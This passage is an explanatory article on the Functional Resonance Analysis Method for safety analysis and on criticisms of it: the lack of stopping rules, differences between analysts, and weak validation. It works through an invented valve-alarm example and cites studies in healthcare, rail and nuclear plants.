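# Criticisms of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM): stopping rules, subjectivity, validation and scale

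## What is FRAM, and what are its models accused of?

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a method for describing how people, organisations and machines carry out a piece of work, and for examining how small, everyday variations in that work can combine to cause an accident. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel introduced it in 2004 and consolidated the theory in a 2012 book. Analysts have since applied it to air crashes, ferry disasters, hospital procedures and nuclear power plants, to understand past events and to identify potential problems in advance. Critics question how far to trust the resulting models.

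FRAM first stood for "Functional Resonance Accident Model". Early users argued at their meetings that it was a method rather than a model, and that it suited complex work in general as well as accidents, according to *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a review that Hollnagel co-wrote. They changed the name and kept the acronym. The review covers 193 documents in English, and far more of them concern aviation than any other field. The number of studies of past accidents held roughly steady over the years, while forward-looking studies multiplied. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, published a guide to the method, *FRAM*, in 2024. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to an AI coding agent that a frontier laboratory uses internally.

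### What Hollnagel made it for

*Introduction to FRAM*, on the method's own website, divides the study of accidents into three stages. Investigators once thought of people as fallible machines and looked for the human error behind an accident. In the 1990s they still looked for error, but traced it to the working conditions that push people into it. Later, researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how systems keep working as conditions change, came to believe that success and failure have the same source.

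Older tools fit the earlier stages. A fault tree, for example, is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Hollnagel wanted a method that would also work when every component did roughly what it should and the result was still bad. His short handbook for users, *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018), bases the method on four principles.

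The first principle is the equivalence of successes and failures. Hollnagel holds that things go right and go wrong in much the same way. Much accident investigation assumes, usually without stating it, that failures have different causes from successes, so finding and removing the bad cause solves the problem. On Hollnagel's view, an analyst should learn how the work normally goes well before asking why it once did not.

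The principle of approximate adjustments explains why. No procedure covers every situation, so people continually adapt their work to the time, tools, staff and information at hand. These are nearly always short or uncertain, so the adaptations are approximate. They are usually good enough but occasionally fail.

Emergence concerns how rough adaptations interact. Variation in one activity is rarely large enough to cause harm alone, or even to count as a failure, but variation in two or more can combine to produce a result out of proportion to any of them. An investigator then can't trace that result to a single broken part.

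Hollnagel uses functional resonance to explain how variations in work combine. In physics, small pushes at the right frequency make a system swing more and more widely. ICAO gives the example of soldiers who march in step across a suspension bridge and set it swaying. In work, variations in several activities can coincide and amplify or damp one another. When they amplify one another, the combined effect can be noticeable even if nobody would have noticed any one variation alone. FRAM borrows the analogy from physics but not the equations. Hollnagel describes the method as more qualitative than quantitative, mostly because there is no generally accepted way to quantify variability.

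He presents the principles as assumptions from which an analysis starts. The analysis itself has four steps:

1. Identify the activities that make up the work, and describe how each depends on the others.
2. Describe how the result of each activity can vary.
3. Look for places where variation in several activities could combine.
4. Recommend ways to monitor and manage the variation, damping what leads to harm and strengthening what helps.

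### Functions, aspects and couplings

FRAM's basic unit is the function, an activity that a person, organisation or machine has to perform to produce a result. Analysts name it with a verb, as in "to triage a patient". Each function connects to others through six aspects and appears in diagrams as a hexagon with one aspect at each corner.

- Input: whatever starts the function, or whatever the function transforms.
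- Output: the result.
- Precondition: something that must be true before the function begins, but that does not start it.
- Resource: something that the function needs or uses up while it runs, such as staff, tools, energy or competence.
- Control: whatever regulates the function, such as a plan, a procedure, an algorithm or the expectations of colleagues.
- Time: constraints of order, duration or deadline.

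Two functions are linked, or coupled, when the Output of one has the same name as an aspect other than Output of the second, so the analyst does not draw the links between hexagons directly. For example, "boiling water" might be the Output of one function and the Input of another. Every Output of a function under study must be used by another function, and each of its other aspects must be the Output of another function. Free software can check this rule.

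Applied strictly, that rule would make a model grow forever, because each new function has aspects that need sources of their own. Hollnagel therefore separates foreground functions, whose variability may affect the outcome and which the analyst examines, from background functions, which the analyst assumes stay constant during the activity. Background functions mark the boundary of the model. A mistaken written instruction can still be a background function, because it does not change during the job. The labels describe a function's role in one particular model, so an analyst who begins to doubt that a background function is stable can move it to the foreground and expand the model around it.

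Most of the information for a FRAM model should come from the people who do the work. Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined, the job as managers and procedures describe it, from work-as-done, the job as people carry it out. FRAM mainly describes work-as-done. Analysts interview staff about ordinary days, preferably at the workplace. They ask how staff know they can begin, what they do when something is missing, and how time pressure changes the job.

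### An alarm in a plant

An invented plant illustrates a FRAM model. Liquid flows through a valve into a heated vessel. If the valve lets in too much, pressure rises, and after a while a relief vent opens and releases steam. Four foreground functions deal with this: to measure pressure (performed by an instrument), to raise the alarm (a device), to inspect the valve (a technician) and to shut the valve (an operator). The plant's management performs one background function, to set the alarm policy, which governs the other four. The model has five functions, about the number Hollnagel advises beginners to start with, and eight couplings.

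| Output | From | To | Arrives as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring order | to set the alarm policy | to measure pressure | Input |
| Alarm criterion | to set the alarm policy | to raise the alarm | Control |
| Deadline | to set the alarm policy | to inspect the valve | Time |
| Deadline | to set the alarm policy | to shut the valve | Time |
| Pressure reading | to measure pressure | to raise the alarm | Input |
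| Alarm | to raise the alarm | to inspect the valve | Input |
| Inspection finding | to inspect the valve | to shut the valve | Input |
| Valve shut | to shut the valve | to measure pressure | Input |

In the last row, the instrument takes a new reading after the operator has shut the valve, to confirm that the pressure is falling. No function here has a Precondition or a Resource. Hollnagel requires at least one Input and one Output for each foreground function, but not all six aspects. He does warn that a model with only Inputs and Outputs is an ordinary flow chart, but this model also has an alarm criterion and a deadline.

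The table describes the model, which contains every coupling that could become active. It does not specify an order of events or a particular day. An instantiation is the set of couplings that do become active in one situation. On a quiet afternoon, only three of the eight couplings become active: the monitoring order starts the instrument, a reading goes to the alarm device, and the device compares it with the criterion. On a bad night, all eight may become active. ICAO loosely compares instantiations to the frames of a film. Analysts look for resonance only in an instantiation, because variability has effects only under particular conditions.

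Before doing so, they describe how each Output can vary, which in the simple form of the method means rating its timing and precision. An Output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all. It can be precise, acceptable or imprecise, judged by what the next function needs. An acceptable Output is usable, but whoever receives it has to adjust a little. The variability may come from inside the function, as when a technician is tired, from its surroundings, as when a manager presses for speed, or from an earlier function through a coupling. Functional resonance depends on this last route. Hollnagel's default assumptions are that machines are stable, people vary often and widely, and organisations vary seldom but widely.

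Suppose the vent opens twenty minutes after the pressure first crosses the alarm limit, and management has set the same twenty-minute deadline for closing the valve. These times are invented, and a standard FRAM analysis would record "too late" or "acceptable" instead of figures. On a usual night the alarm sounds after two minutes, the inspection takes eight and closing the valve takes five, so the valve is closed at minute fifteen, five minutes before the deadline.

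That night the readings are jumpy. The device sounds only when several readings in a row agree, so that it doesn't ring at every spike, and the alarm comes after five minutes rather than two. It has been this late before. The technician knows the deadline and that some of the time has gone, so she takes six minutes instead of eight and skips her usual test of the handwheel. She correctly reports that the valve is letting through too much and should be shut, but not that the wheel is stiff. The operator arrives without the long key that a stiff wheel needs, goes back for it, and takes eleven minutes instead of five. At minute twenty the vent opens, as designed, and scalds him. The valve is shut two minutes later.

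| Night | Alarm | Inspection | Shutting | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Late alarm only | 5 | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| Hurried inspection only | 2 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 11 | 22 |

Either variation alone would have passed unnoticed. Nothing failed. The instrument read correctly, the alarm sounded, the technician diagnosed the fault, the operator closed the valve and the vent worked. An investigator looking for a broken component would find none, and one looking for human error could blame only a skipped check that the technician has probably skipped on other busy nights. The two variations were also connected, because the late alarm, acting through the inspection's Input, and the deadline, acting through its Time aspect, together caused the hurry. The remedies from such an analysis therefore concern the couplings. The plant could hang the key beside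 the valve, so that an incomplete finding does not hinder the operator, or it could start inspections on a provisional alarm.

To foresee any of this, the analyst would have had to mark the alarm as variable, although FRAM treats machines as stable by default. That would have required someone to know about the jumpy readings.

A FRAM function describes what has to be done without specifying how. The device that raises the alarm might use a fixed threshold and sound when the pressure passes a set number of bar. Or it might use a classifier, a program that has learned from past records which patterns of readings came before trouble, and sound when the classifier's score passes a cut-off. In both cases "To raise the alarm" keeps its name, its hexagon and its three couplings, so the diagram looks the same.

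### Reliability, validity and four complaints

*Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* (Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler, 2022) applies two standards from the wider study of ergonomics methods to FRAM. A method is reliable to the degree that different people who use it get the same result, and that one person gets the same result again later. If two analysts visited the plant separately, FRAM would be reliable to the extent that both found these five functions and eight couplings.

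Validity is the degree to which a model is right for its purpose. An unreliable method cannot be valid, though a reliable one can be wrong in the same way every time. Grabbe and colleagues apply three kinds of validity to FRAM:

- Construct validity means that the theory underneath is sound. For FRAM that theory includes the four principles.
- Content validity means that people who know the work find the model credible. The technician and the operator would look at the alarm diagram and recognise their jobs in it, or they would not.
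- Predictive validity means that what the model forecasts comes true. The alarm model implies that a later alarm will change what the technician reports, and an experimenter could delay some alarms and watch.

Grabbe and colleagues rank predictive validity highest, but testing it is not straightforward for FRAM. A model has no fixed sequence of events, so researchers can test only an instantiation of it, and a good result in one situation does not carry over to others. Nor does a model produce absolute quantities, such as the number of accidents a year, that they could compare with records. They can, however, alter one function and check whether the functions after it change as the model implies, as the three researchers later did with drivers in a simulator.

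Much of the criticism of FRAM comes from people who work with it, and *Explore the Foundations of FRAM*, also on the official website, lists effort, expertise, judgement and transparency as requirements of the method. Patriarca and colleagues write that there are "no clear stop rules", so analysts must decide for themselves when to stop adding functions and detail. According to Grabbe and colleagues, a model depends so heavily on who builds it that two analysts, or one analyst on two occasions, are unlikely to produce the same one. They also object that nobody has done a proper formal test of FRAM's validity, and that users have mostly relied on asking experts whether a model looks right. A large model, such as the one with 285 functions that Grabbe's group needed to describe one car overtaking another, can also have a diagram too crowded to read and more couplings than anyone has time to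 examine.

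## How does an analyst know when a FRAM model is finished?

The complaint that FRAM has no stopping rule combines three separate decisions. The analyst has to set the model's boundary, or how far it extends. The alarm model might or might not include the office that draws up the technicians' rota, or the workshop that last serviced the valve. She also has to choose a granularity, or how finely to divide the work. "To inspect the valve" could stay a single function or become three: to walk to the valve, to read its position and to test the handwheel. Finally, she has to decide how many instantiations to examine, which at the plant means how many different nights to think through.

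A model can be sound in one of these respects and weak in another. The five-function alarm model shows how a late alarm hurries the technician, but it is so coarse that it can show the skipped handwheel test only as an incomplete finding. If the test were its own function, the analyst would record that its Output never arrived. If she considers only quiet afternoons, when the alarm never sounds, she will find nothing wrong with either version.

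### Hollnagel's advice on where to stop

Hollnagel's handbook gives a "practical stop rule" for the model's boundary, which is to stop expanding the model when it reaches a background function. FRAM's glossary (2016), on the method's website, has a "semi-explicit" version, in which the analyst continues until no function has unexplained variability. The glossary treats this as the same as reaching functions that she can assume to be stable, but the two are equivalent only if the assumption is true. An analyst explains a function's variability by tracing it to something, whereas she can assume a function is stable without examining it.

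Hollnagel is more permissive about granularity. He holds that there is no single correct level of description and that one model will usually mix several. If a foreground function varies significantly, the analyst may break it into smaller ones. In *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment*, a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel (2013) adds that the right level is in principle the one at which a function's variability has an impact.

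That report also shows what happens in practice, when Hollnagel demonstrates FRAM on the Ringhals nuclear plant's plan to put two of its reactors under a common organisation. The plant's documents described the work only in broad terms, so he kept his analysis at the same level and began with one large function, planning. Planning needs competent staff, so he added a second function, training. Training needs competent instructors, which he calls almost paradoxical, since instructors need training too. Planning also needs manpower, which he supposed some function higher in the organisation would supply, but he did not describe that function. The documents therefore determined the model's level of detail, and its boundary was the point where he ended the illustration. This is no fault in the report, since he was illustrating a method with little material.

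Hollnagel expects that in a full study the set of functions will "sooner or later converge" on one that represents the activity for the people involved in the analysis, but he gives no test for when this has happened. A different group might settle on a different set.

FRAM gives even less guidance on choosing instantiations. An accident investigator has one obvious case, the accident itself, but someone assessing future risk needs a set of them. FRAM's *Prospective Analysis* bases the selection on "a good understanding of the domain", as in other kinds of risk assessment. It gives no minimum number and no test for whether the set is representative.

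### What the software checks

Hollnagel makes a stronger claim about the functions themselves, writing that an analyst can start a model anywhere because the method will ensure that the finished model is complete. FRAM's instructions for building a model add the condition that the analyst uses the method consistently. The claim depends on the rule against loose ends, because following each loose end leads the analyst from one function to the next.

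The FRAM Model Visualiser, the free program in which analysts draw their models, applies the rule by putting a red ring around any "orphan", an aspect that no other function supplies or uses. Its exported reports also highlight orphans in red, according to FRAM's *FMV instructions* (2024). Hollnagel also wrote the FRAM Model Interpreter, which simulates how an activity would unfold. The Visualiser now includes the basic version of the Interpreter, according to FRAM's page on the Interpreter.

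*Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hill and Slater, 2024) describes the Interpreter's checks. Before a simulation can begin, the model must contain no orphans, no function may feed its Output directly back to itself, and every foreground function must have at least one Input and one Output. The program then works through the model in cycles and records which couplings become active, so it can detect functions that would wait forever because they depend on each other.

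The alarm model passes the checks on its connections, but it would stall if run on the software's default settings. By default, a function acts once all its aspects are present (Cambrensis, 2024). "To measure pressure" has two Inputs, the monitoring order and the closed valve. The operator cannot close the valve without an inspection finding, the technician will not inspect without an alarm, and the alarm device needs a pressure reading. The pressure reading and the closed valve therefore each depend on the other, so neither can happen first. The model also has no exit function, and by default a run ends when all the exit functions have activated.

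Two changes solve this. The analyst can specify that either Input is enough to start the instrument, and she can add a sixth function, "to resume normal running", which receives the closed valve. A bad night then runs like this:

| Cycle | Function that acts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | to set the alarm policy | monitoring order, alarm criterion, deadline |
| 1 | to measure pressure | pressure reading |
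| 2 | to raise the alarm | alarm |
| 3 | to inspect the valve | inspection finding |
| 4 | to shut the valve | valve shut |
| 5 | to measure pressure, to resume normal running | new reading; the run ends |

The Interpreter would have been useful here, because the drawing alone did not show whether the plant's instrument needs both Inputs or only one.

The repaired model still leaves out staffing. Suppose one technician covers both this vessel and another unit across the yard at night. If the technician is busy at the other unit when the alarm sounds and needs six minutes to get away, the usual fifteen minutes become twenty-one. That is a minute too long, so the vent opens even though the alarm was prompt and the inspection thorough.

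The software would not have warned the analyst with a red ring, because it checks only aspects that somebody has described. "To inspect the valve" has no Resource in the model, and FRAM does not require one. If the analyst had entered "technician on duty" as a Resource, a red ring would have appeared and stayed until she added a function to supply it, such as "to staff the night shift".

Hollnagel's teaching example, a recipe for cup noodles, shows both effects. He gives the function of waiting a Time aspect, "2-3 minutes". No function supplies that aspect, so a ring marks it as loose, and he adds a function, "to read the instructions", as its source. He also remarks that waiting arguably needs a clock or timer, but sets that aside for the time being, and nothing in the model marks the clock as missing. He calls a model without loose aspects "syntactically complete". The term is fair, because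 such a model can still leave something out, just as a grammatical passage can lack a sentence.

Interviews are FRAM's safeguard against such an omission. Hollnagel's suggested questions include how stable the staffing is and what happens when it is short. An analyst who asks the night technician these questions will probably hear about the other unit.

### Closing the model by assuming stability

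Suppose the analyst adds "to staff the night shift" to the model. That function in turn needs things such as a budget, a manager and a list of who is on leave. To avoid following all of these, she describes only its Output. The Visualiser automatically classes any function with only Outputs or only Inputs as a background function, and under the rule it needs no further description. The ring disappears and the model is closed.

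By stopping here, the analyst has also claimed that staffing at the plant does not vary. She may have checked the rotas or just run out of time, but the diagram is the same either way, because the software works out the label from what she left blank. FRAM's instructions recommend "dummy" functions as placeholders in early drafts, and say that they mark where the analysis stops. That is sensible in a first draft, but if a placeholder stays in the final model, a reader will assume the analyst made a considered judgement to stop there.

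Hollnagel requires a background function to stay constant only during the activity, and he names the right level of staffing as a typical thing for one to supply. The rota does not change in the twenty minutes between the alarm and the vent. By his definition, staffing is therefore a legitimate background function whether one technician is on duty or two, although, as with the mistaken instruction, what stays constant may not be adequate.

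So an analyst can capture the difference between a well-staffed night and a thinly staffed one only through her choice of instantiations, the decision for which FRAM has the least guidance. If she examines only well-staffed nights, her model will include staffing and pass every check but miss the danger. A function may also drift in the months after she describes it, which is a particular worry with software that its makers keep updating.

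The claim that FRAM has no stopping rule is too strong for the model's boundary, where an analyst can stop at functions that will not vary. However, she has no way to establish that a function will not vary. On granularity, Hollnagel gives a reason to divide a function but doesn't say when further division becomes pointless. The critics are right that there is no stopping rule for instantiations.

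The boundary rule is also circular. Analysts use FRAM to find out which variability matters, but to apply the rule they must already know which functions vary. A defender can reply that the process is iterative, so analysts start with assumptions and revise them after the analysis. Hollnagel does tell them to ask whether the Output of any background function could vary. But under FRAM's instructions, analysts need not describe the variability of background functions, since by definition they have none. This gives analysts little reason to return to these functions, which are the ones most in need of a second look.

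FRAM's *Strengths & Weaknesses* lists the need for imagination among the method's weaknesses, but not the problem of when to stop. It explains that FRAM is meant to guide an analysis, not automate it. That is a reasonable defence of a method for experts, but it leaves the expert to decide when the analysis is finished.

### The same problem in accident investigation

Investigators had this difficulty long before FRAM. Anyone who traces an accident back through its causes must stop somewhere, and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1990 that investigators seldom state a rule for when to stop. They stop when the information runs out, when they reach something abnormal and familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. The "cause" in the final report therefore depends partly on what information the investigator had and what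 they recognised or could fix.

FRAM avoids some of these problems. The analyst starts with a broad picture of ordinary work before going into detail, and because she doesn't work back from a failure, there is no culprit to stop at. Limited information still constrains her, as it did analysts at Ringhals. Familiarity also still affects where she stops, because she is readiest to call a function stable if it has never given her trouble.

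Hollnagel has made a related criticism of other methods. In 2009 he, Jonas Lundberg and Carl Rollenhagen examined eight accident investigation manuals and concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions about accidents in its manual. They called this "what you look for is what you find". In the handbook, Hollnagel argues that nearly all methods carry such an embedded model, usually unnoticed, but that FRAM does not, because it has no built-in levels, list of causes or fixed structure into which the analyst must fit the work.

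It is true that an analyst using FRAM cannot stop because she has ticked off a category of cause. But the method has six aspects, which Hollnagel admits could have been others. It also assumes by default that machines are stable, which can determine what she finds, much as the manuals determined what their users found. At the plant, that assumption would lead her to stop at the pressure instrument and miss the erratic readings.

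### What analysts use instead

Patriarca and colleagues, who complain in their review of the lack of clear stop rules, also report several attempts to supply something firmer.

Most of these concern granularity. As early as 2007, some users wanted to arrange functions in layers, and Patriarca and others later developed a framework that sorts each function by how abstract it is and who performs it. At the plant, "to protect the vessel" would go in a high layer and "to test the handwheel" in a low one, under the technician. This lets an analyst keep to one level within a layer and tell readers which one, but she still has to choose the lowest layer herself.

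Li and colleagues drew on ACAT, a classification of accident causes, and generated functions from the idea of a closed control loop, in which somebody measures a state, acts on it and measures again. According to the review, this brought out more constraints and deeper contributing factors in a case study of hazardous industries. An analyst can easily spot a missing measurement or action in a loop, but she can't tell from it how many loops the system has. The alarm model already forms a closed loop, from the reading round to the closed valve and back to a new reading, and that loop was complete without staffing. The review also mentions a protocol, which it calls tentative, that would partly automate the search for couplings by following matter, energy and information.

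A simpler substitute, taken from ordinary field research, is to stop interviewing when new interviews no longer add functions. This gives the analyst a way to test for the convergence Hollnagel expects and to report the result, for instance as three interviews in a row with nothing new. The test shows that the people she interviewed have little more to say in answer to her questions, but not that she interviewed the right people. If she interviews only the day shift, which always has two technicians, new interviews will stop adding functions even though nobody has mentioned staffing. People also fail to mention what they take for granted, which is why Hollnagel suggests asking about it.

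Using several kinds of source helps an analyst judge whether anything is missing from the model. More than half of the studies in the review used three or more, such as interviews, observation and written procedures, but about 30 percent used only one. A staff rota may include details that no interviewee mentioned. If all the sources come from the same shift, however, their agreement is still weak evidence that the model is complete.

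Hollnagel also recommends showing the model to people who know the work but are not on the analysis team. *A novel approach to explore Safety-I and Safety-II perspectives*, a paper on simulation exercises, puts external peer review before the Interpreter. This order makes sense because reviewers can notice a missing function, while the software can only detect an unconnected one. The model in that paper was small enough for reviewers to check every function easily. A large model is harder to review this way because couplings multiply as functions are added.

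Agreement within the team is a less useful stopping rule than it sounds. FRAM's instructions suggest that any member may veto a proposed aspect, to keep early drafts from filling up with detail. But a member who regards the technician's availability as someone else's responsibility can also use the veto to remove staffing from the model, and no red ring will mark the omission.

An analyst can address the assumption that background functions are stable by listing them and noting why she believes each is steady and over what period. She can then treat the doubtful ones as variable and see whether her conclusions change. This does not help with functions missing from the model, but it lets readers check the assumptions she has listed. For example, a reader who sees "to staff the night shift: two technicians, according to the manager" can look at the rota.

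## Would two analysts build the same model?

Two analysts studying the same plant can differ on where to stop, whom to interview, what counts as one function, which aspect a link belongs to, how much each Output varies and which situations to consider. Critics object that the finished model may therefore depend as much on the analyst as on the work being modelled.

### Where judgement enters

Circumstances often determine whom an analyst hears from. In *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022) review five of their own studies in hospitals and dental practices. On a surgical emergency unit, the pandemic restricted access after some early observations, so the researchers relied on two workshops and interviews with 31 people. Their neurosurgery study used documents, ten hours of observation, interviews and a survey, and took 320 person-hours.

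In *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, McMillan (2026) modelled how staff at a British veterinary hospital give drugs by infusion, a steady flow into a vein. He worked alone and had no formal training in FRAM. He judged interviews and observation unfeasible, so he used the hospital's written procedures and an anonymous online survey, and could not ask follow-up questions. Of the 45 people who answered the survey, 24 worked on the wards and only 5 in the pharmacy.

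FRAM also leaves open what counts as one function. Hollnagel's handbook presents FRAM descriptions as scale invariant, meaning that an analyst describes large and small processes in the same way. That keeps the method simple, but it also means the notation doesn't show how large a function should be. The neurosurgery researchers described one patient pathway with 64 functions, then grouped those into 20 broader ones, and the 20 into 7. McMillan turned a written procedure of seven tasks into a model with 43 functions (his abstract gives 45).

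Analysts also have to assign each link to an aspect. McMillan writes that the distinction between a prerequisite, his word for a Precondition, and a Resource "can seem somewhat semantic", and he doubts that it helps much in building a model or finding solutions. The long key at the alarm plant supports his view. An analyst could enter it as a Precondition of shutting the valve, because the operator needs it before he starts, or as a Resource, because he uses it while he turns the wheel. Either way, the operator cannot shut a stiff valve without the key, and the remedy is to hang it beside the valve.

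The distinction matters more for something that can become unavailable partway through. An analyst who lists an infusion pump only as a Precondition, which has to hold only at the start, cannot model the problem that arises if a colleague borrows the pump mid-treatment.

Confusing an Input with a Precondition can also change the result. If the alarm is the Input of the inspection, the technician sets out when it sounds. If it is only a Precondition, something else has to send her, perhaps a call from a supervisor, and the model needs a function for making that call. Suppose the supervisor takes three minutes. The usual time then rises from fifteen minutes to eighteen, and on a night with a late alarm it reaches twenty-one, so the vent opens even after a thorough inspection. An analyst can find out which aspect the alarm is by asking the technician what makes her set out.

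Analysts differ in how they describe variability as well as in how much they report. The neurosurgery researchers surveyed 15 staff about every function and converted the answers into probability distributions. On the surgical emergency unit, the researchers recorded how staff described a variation, why it arose and what it might affect, and they chose not to sort variations into wanted and unwanted. Even if both methods were applied to the same ward, it would be hard to tell whether the results agreed.

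The choice of instantiations then determines which variations an analyst ever considers together.

### Two models of one alarm

Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each spend a week at the invented plant. Ana talks to the technician and the operator on the night shift. Ben talks to a technician and an operator on the day shift, and to the instrument engineer. Both follow Hollnagel's advice to ask the people who do the work.

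Ana hears that on busy nights the technician skips the handwheel test, and that the operator sometimes then has to go back for the long key. Nobody mentions the pressure readings to her, so she keeps FRAM's default assumption that machines are stable. The engineer tells Ben that jumpy readings can delay the alarm to five minutes. But the day technicians work in pairs and always test the handwheel, so he has no reason to think the inspection varies.

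| Judgement | Ana | Ben | What the difference changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the valve | One function | Two: to diagnose the fault, to test the handwheel | The drawing |
| The twenty-minute deadline | Time | Control, as a rule set by management | The drawing |
| Timing of the alarm | On time | Sometimes too late | The conclusion |
| Precision of the inspection | Sometimes imprecise | Precise | The conclusion |
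| Night examined | Prompt alarm, hurried inspection | Late alarm, full inspection | The conclusion |

With the same invented times as before, the operator shuts the valve after nineteen minutes on Ana's bad night and after eighteen on Ben's, in both cases before the vent opens. Ana may suggest hanging up the key and Ben a steadier instrument. Neither has grounds to call the matter urgent, because the scalding happens on a night when both variations occur, and each has modelled only one.

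The two analysts' drawings differ for reasons unrelated to the danger. Ben draws a separate hexagon for the test that the night technician skips, but he doesn't know she skips it because nobody told him. Moving the deadline from Time to Control shifts a line to another corner of the hexagon, but the technician still has twenty minutes.

Ana and Ben give the same wrong answer about whether the valve closes in time, so their disagreement over ratings is more useful to the plant's managers. An hour together would be enough for them to notice that each had treated as steady something the other knew to vary, and to ask what happens when both things vary at once.

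### The test that nobody has run

Grabbe and colleagues expect two FRAM users to draw different models and derive different risks. They therefore consider it inappropriate to check FRAM's reliability in the usual way, by repeating an analysis and comparing the results, particularly for large models. They think nobody can prove that a FRAM model is reliable, but analysts can make it more reliable by combining methods and sources.

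Part of this argument fails, because expecting a method to do badly in a test is no reason to skip the test. Researchers also cannot know that extra sources make FRAM more reliable unless they measure its reliability with and without them. Grabbe and colleagues do recommend that researchers retest small models.

The difficulty of scoring is a better reason for their caution about large models. Ana has five functions and Ben six, and four of these have the same names. A researcher who counts only identical names finds four matches among seven different functions, or 57 percent. One who accepts Ben's two inspection functions as equivalent to Ana's single one finds complete agreement. Neither score reflects the analysts' disagreement about the alarm. With hundreds of functions, the researcher would have to make many such decisions, so the score would depend on the researcher too. Comparing the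 variability ratings and the recommendations would be more informative than comparing the diagrams.

There seems to be no published study in which independent teams built FRAM models of the same work. The closest evidence comes from a study of fluoride varnish, a treatment that protects children's teeth, which is one of the five studies Sujan and colleagues discuss. Two researchers separately coded functions from interview excerpts, questionnaire results and workshop notes, and reached a coding reliability of 84 percent before settling their disagreements by discussion. That is respectable, but both were sorting the same material for the same model. A second team would have interviewed other dentists and asked other questions, and Ana and Ben diverged at that stage.

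McMillan needed about 40 hours to build his model once he had the survey answers, so a second analyst could run a retest in about a working week, using the same answers and procedures. Any differences between the two models would come from the analysis alone. A third analyst could run a new survey at the same hospital to show how much the choice of informants adds to the differences. Researchers have run similar retests on several other safety methods.

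If several teams modelled the same work and their FRAM models agreed poorly, one of the models might still be correct. But most hospitals and plants pay for only one analysis, and their managers could not tell whether theirs was the correct one.

### How safety experts traced resonance

There is some evidence about a later stage of the analysis, when analysts look for ways variability can spread. Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, recruited 29 safety experts with experience in the rail, aviation, oil and gas, and nuclear industries. They interviewed 11 about how they choose methods and put the other 18 into two focus groups. Thirteen of the 18, all safety managers or incident investigators at a European rail agency, had experience or prior knowledge of FRAM. The other five were human factors practitioners, specialists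 in how people interact with their work, and had little or no experience of it.

The focus groups considered how staff block a railway line so that a maintenance crew can work on it. A signaller authorises train movements, a controller sets up safe working on the site, and a handsignaller gives extra warning to drivers. Participants had a list of steps, from requesting the block to authorising it. They read Hollnagel's definitions of emergence and resonance and looked for ways variation in one step might affect others.

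| Result | Prior experience of FRAM (13 people) | Little or none (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Understood emergence and resonance | 11 | 3 |
| Found complex instantiations | 10 | 2 |
| Had difficulty finding instantiations | 0 | 3 |

Experience seems to help, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this wide in favour of the experienced group would still occur about 18 percent of the time. The groups also differed in profession, so the gap may come as much from years of investigating rail incidents as from experience with FRAM.

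Farooqi and colleagues counted an instantiation as complex if it connected steps that did not directly follow one another. The participants found six. In one, somebody gives the wrong details when requesting the block, and staff later put the protection in the wrong place. In another, the signaller misjudges the gap between trains and lets the crew onto the line while a train is still in the section.

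All six examples start with variation in a single step and trace its effects through the later steps. Some participants talked of a "knock-on effect", which describes the examples well. FRAM's distinctive claim is about variations in several functions that reinforce one another, like the late alarm and the skipped test. Two groups could have agreed on all six examples without finding such a combination.

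In three of the six, the participants gave the affected steps as "all". One participant said that the outcome was "too vague for practical use", and another said, "I was really confused, because I didn't know how far to go." Everyone had the same list of steps, so these problems arose even without anyone having to choose informants or functions.

Farooqi and colleagues show that some professionals cannot yet trace resonance from a written definition, and that most of those who know FRAM can find at least indirect effects. They counted how many people succeeded but did not measure how often two groups found the same thing.

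### A description or an interpretation

Sujan and colleagues question whether two analysts ought to agree. They say people use FRAM with two different ideas of what a model is. In computational FRAM, the analyst assumes that a reasonably objective account of a system is possible, sometimes one precise enough to calculate how variability spreads through it. In reflexive FRAM, the analyst treats each worker's account as one perspective, tied to a particular time and place, and presents the model as an interpretation of those perspectives.

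The neurosurgery study is their example of the computational kind. The researchers fed the survey's probability distributions into a simulation and ranked each coupling by how likely a function was to resonate and by how many functions lay downstream of it. Couplings that involved communication ranked highest on both, and the surgical team agreed on four moments at which to pause and check with one another. If a second team had ranked the couplings quite differently, the hospital would have had reason to doubt the first ranking. Sujan and colleagues accept this, and write that anyone who uses FRAM in this way can expect different analysts to produce largely similar models.

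Sujan and colleagues place their study of the surgical emergency unit in the reflexive category. They asked what the variation in everyday work showed about the staff's ability to monitor, respond, anticipate and learn. Their suggestions included more occasions for doctors and nurses to share worries about a patient, and plans that several departments draw up together from the start. They hold that two analysts using this approach can reasonably give different accounts without either analysis being worse for it, but they expect analysts to examine their own part in the result, including the assumptions and values that shaped it.

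The reply is convincing where workers disagree about the work. Another of the five studies looked at how hospitals manage blood-thinning drugs before heart and chest surgery. Members of one discipline felt responsible for a task, but others said that discipline often omitted it and somebody else did it. One analyst might assign the task to that discipline, and another to the people who reportedly did it. The disagreement among the staff is itself a finding, and a single agreed diagram could hide it.

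But this reply does not cover Ana and Ben. Whether the alarm can take five minutes is a fact about an instrument, and Ana got it wrong. Reflexive accounts contain many such factual claims, about who is on duty, what equipment is missing and which checks people skip. Recommendations add more, since the advice to hang up a key assumes that the valve will then be shut sooner. Two analysts can emphasise different things and both do sound work, but not if they contradict each other about the alarm.

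Something must therefore take the place of agreement as a standard for reflexive studies. Sujan and colleagues ask for a "convincing and meaningful" story about the system. That is a weak test on its own, since a well-told story can convince people and still be wrong. Grabbe and colleagues refer to four criteria from qualitative research that give a reader more to check:

- Credibility: people who know the work recognise the account.
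- Transferability: the analyst describes the setting fully enough for others to judge whether the findings apply to theirs.
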